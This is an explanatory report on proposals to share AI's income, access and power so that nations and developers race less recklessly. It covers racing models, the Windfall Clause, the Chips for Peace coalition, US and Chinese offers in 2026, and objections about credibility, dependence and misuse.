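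Gan's results also support sharing income, since they suggest that competition for the prize causes much of the danger. This competition accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing if full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. Gan assumed the 75 and 25 per cent chances rather than measuring them.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

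All three models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a similar position. Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

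The two researchers had predicted that players facing a 90 per cent maximum would be more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players made more unsafe choices when behind and fewer when ahead.

That finding is the closest thing to direct evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, but it isn't strong. The effect of a player's position was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor: players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. If governments behave like this, the leaders' carelessness may do more to make laggards careless than the size of the gap does.

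### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* fixes the gap Δ before the race begins, so a laggard can't narrow it by spending its share of the income on chips. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever anyone spends, so no deal in its model could persuade a state to slow its research. In reality, money can buy some capability. A payment that reduced *e* by 60 per cent would backfire in the first model if the laggard used it to close more than 60 per cent of the gap.

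Neither model includes misuse. The only danger is an accident that harms everyone. Every player is a developer, so the models leave out fraudsters who use downloaded AI and countries with no AI industry. They can therefore help in judging a deal between the United States and China, but they are almost no help in judging whether cheaper AI in Nigeria would reduce scams.

Both models also treat *e* as a number that somebody could lower, but neither shows how much of a government's dislike of losing is about money. If Chinese leaders mainly fear American military superiority, a share of OpenAI's profits might hardly reduce that dislike.

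### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing income is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues published in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely. A threshold of 1 per cent of world output, for example, would be more than $1 trillion a year. The UN panel put the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $72 billion, so neither would owe anything yet under that threshold.

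*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the racing model above. The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. How much this reduces racing depends on *d*, which represents the competitors' opinion of the causes that receive the money. When *d* is 0, they value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and when it is 1, they consider a donation as bad as a disaster.

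**new cost of losing = e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)**

If *e* is 1, companies pledge 60 per cent and *d* is 0, the cost of losing falls to 0.4. With a gap of 0.2, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as in the second row of the earlier table. If *d* is 0.4, the cost of losing falls only to about 0.53 and safety rises to 0.38. If *d* is 1, the pledge has no effect. The choice of recipients matters as much as the size of the pledge, because a Chinese developer may not feel much better about losing if the American winner gives its profits to a charity in California.

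Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing. With two companies and *e* at 0.5, both do better by pledging the whole prize if *d* is at most about 0.4, because a smaller chance of disaster is worth more to them than the money. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. Bova and colleagues also found that companies rarely wanted to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead.

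However, the clause in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company can block it by refusing. Bova and his colleagues also assume that the winner pays, though they point out that a company with so much wealth might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce payment.

### Sharing as part of a bargain

A company that signs the Windfall Clause sets no conditions on the people who receive the money. Other proposals make sharing conditional on restraint, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

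In "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe proposes a coalition of countries, probably led by the United States. Members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous systems away from non-members, and share AI's benefits with one another to compensate for the cost of regulation. The penalty for staying out would be exclusion. This fits the evidence that the threat of exclusion can restrain governments with something to lose, but that threat would give no new reason for restraint to a government that was never going to join.

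Michel Justen, whom Dennis and colleagues cite on strategic sharing, deals more directly with rivals. He distinguishes benefits, such as money or supervised access to a model, from power, such as a vote on how the leader uses its most advanced systems. Benefits alone may persuade a small country to adopt safety rules. China would probably want a share of power before it gave up its own frontier programme, because an American government that had won the race could stop sending the benefits.

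Justen also describes ways to share systems without giving away the newest capabilities. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, tools for a single purpose, such as medicine, or hosted access with a limit on speed. These options reduce the danger but make the offer less attractive. Chinese open-weight models are about seven months behind the best American ones, so a model three generations old might be worse than one a country can download for free.

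In a framework published from Oxford in December 2025, Adan and colleagues set out both donors' obligations and what poorer countries must themselves put in place before they can use transferred technology. They also want to transfer technology while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, and these aims conflict whenever the same model can do both useful and harmful work.

### What governments offered in 2026

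China has made the broadest offer. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. On 17 June 2026, five days after the American ban on foreign access, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China was speeding up the organisation's creation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation, and China's cheap or free models, with the G7's talks that week about access for "trusted partners".

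A month later in Shanghai, Chinese officials promoted a package of training and infrastructure to developing countries, along with China's bid for more influence over global AI rules (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. If many governments agree with him, they may prefer whichever supplier attaches the fewest safety conditions.

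The main American offer is commercial. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers, with government loans and guarantees for some packages. That December, the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Its early members included Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all had advanced technology industries and so had something to offer in return.

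None of these offers closely resembles the researchers' proposals. The American programmes reward buyers and suppliers, and the G7's idea would reward allies. These countries are useful to the United States, but few people worry that they will use AI to attack anyone. Russia, Iran and North Korea are unlikely to qualify as trusted partners. China's invitation is open to them, but they already have access to Chinese open-weight models.

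Competition between the United States and China weakens American threats to withdraw access to AI, because countries can turn to China instead. This protects them from bullying, but it would also make it harder for the United States to insist on safety rules. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem after India's 1974 test and dealt with it by coordinating their export conditions. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI.

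### Would markets do the job anyway?

Sharing schemes may be unnecessary, because companies want customers and prices are falling. For example, OpenAI offers a cheaper plan in India, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. Dennis and colleagues reply that sharing could still make AI's benefits arrive sooner.

The objection applies mainly to sharing access, because falling prices have spread basic chatbots but not income or training capacity. It also implies, though its supporters seldom mention this, that if people can get a capable model anyway, giving them supervised access to a similar one adds little to what they can do.

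### Would the leaders keep their promises?

Rich countries have a poor record of keeping promises to share wealth. Most of them have long accepted a UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI has also changed its plans for sharing profit. It began with a limit on investors' returns, and any profit above the limit would have gone to a non-profit organisation. In October 2025 the company dropped the limit in a restructuring that left the non-profit with a stake of about 26 per cent.

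Supporters have suggested that governments could write the commitments into treaties, put money into an account that an outside body controls, or proceed in small steps that each side can reverse. Under a step-by-step deal, the side that is behind might pause its frontier programme without dismantling it, and restart if the benefits stopped.

These remedies all work only if other countries can still punish the leader. A country whose AI gave it overwhelming military superiority could break a treaty with little fear of punishment, and its rivals would know this before they signed. A promise to share is therefore least believable in the case that advocates worry about most, a race that one side wins outright. It is more believable in a slower contest, where the leader expects to need its partners' markets, minerals and political support for decades.

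Promising to share AI's benefits and then failing to do so could also be worse than never promising. Countries that had planned around the benefits would be more vulnerable after losing them, and groups have been more likely to start civil wars after losing power than when they simply lacked it. A modest scheme may therefore be safer than a generous one if a new government is less likely to cancel it.

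### Help that creates dependence

Leading states could use sharing as leverage over other countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how a government might put new limits on a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them in return for political concessions. Nothing suggests that the United States planned the June 2026 ban for this purpose, but it left allies asking to regain access they had only just received.

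Even well-intentioned schemes can tie a country to one supplier. A provider may require recipients to use its cloud service or forbid them to develop competing models. Some projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, a climate scheme meant to help poorer countries obtain green technology, came with patent terms that stopped recipients from adapting what they received.

Wiaterek and Snoeij think the remedy is bargaining power. They suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand better terms for itself and other developing countries. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design benefit-sharing schemes and to have more say in AI governance generally. They cite a UN finding that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives, while the G7 members had joined all seven.

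The threat of losing AI access could discourage countries from misusing it, much as Sweden and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs partly because the United States could stop supplying their reactors. A provider that can withdraw access to punish misuse can also withdraw it over a trade dispute, and that risk can't be removed completely without also giving up the restraint. An independent body with published rules could decide when a withdrawal was justified, but the United States and China would have to let it overrule them.

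### Wider access to dangerous capability

The most serious objection to sharing is that it helps people who already want to do harm. Hosted access poses less of this risk than downloadable weights, because the provider can limit how far customers modify the model and can cut off those who break the rules.

Another option is to share things that are hard to misuse. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure, such as cables and mobile phone masts, and with AI tools for health or farming. Rivals sometimes share protective technology. The United States gives other countries, including China, data on the positions of objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. AI that spots disease outbreaks might be shared in the same way. Security tools are harder to share safely because attackers can use them too.

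These safer options would do a lot of good, but they would probably have little effect on misuse or reckless development. Most of the people they would help, such as farmers who need better weather forecasts, were unlikely to misuse AI anyway, and a government that wants its own frontier model will not give up that goal in return for tools like a crop-disease app. The offers that might change a dangerous government's behaviour, such as frontier access, large amounts of compute or a share of control, would also add most to its power.

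### What anyone has paid for

Commitments of money are small so far. The main examples that Dennis and colleagues found up to January 2025 were:

- **Development projects in Africa:** Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) in 2023.
- **The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI:** this American-led group pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries.
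- **American export loans:** the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign customers buy American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.
- **Kenya:** Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion package of digital investment that included a laboratory for local start-ups.

The first two add up to about $200 million, which is what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters every three hours in 2026. The Kenyan project is larger, but it is an investment from which the companies hope to profit, and the data centre has been announced but not finished.

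Dennis and colleagues judged that none of the existing schemes was large or inclusive enough to count as a global system of benefit sharing. OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain they knew of whose structure required it to hand over profits above a threshold, and it has since removed that requirement. No leading developer is therefore known to have in place the form of sharing that looks safest in the racing models, a binding claim on the winner's income.
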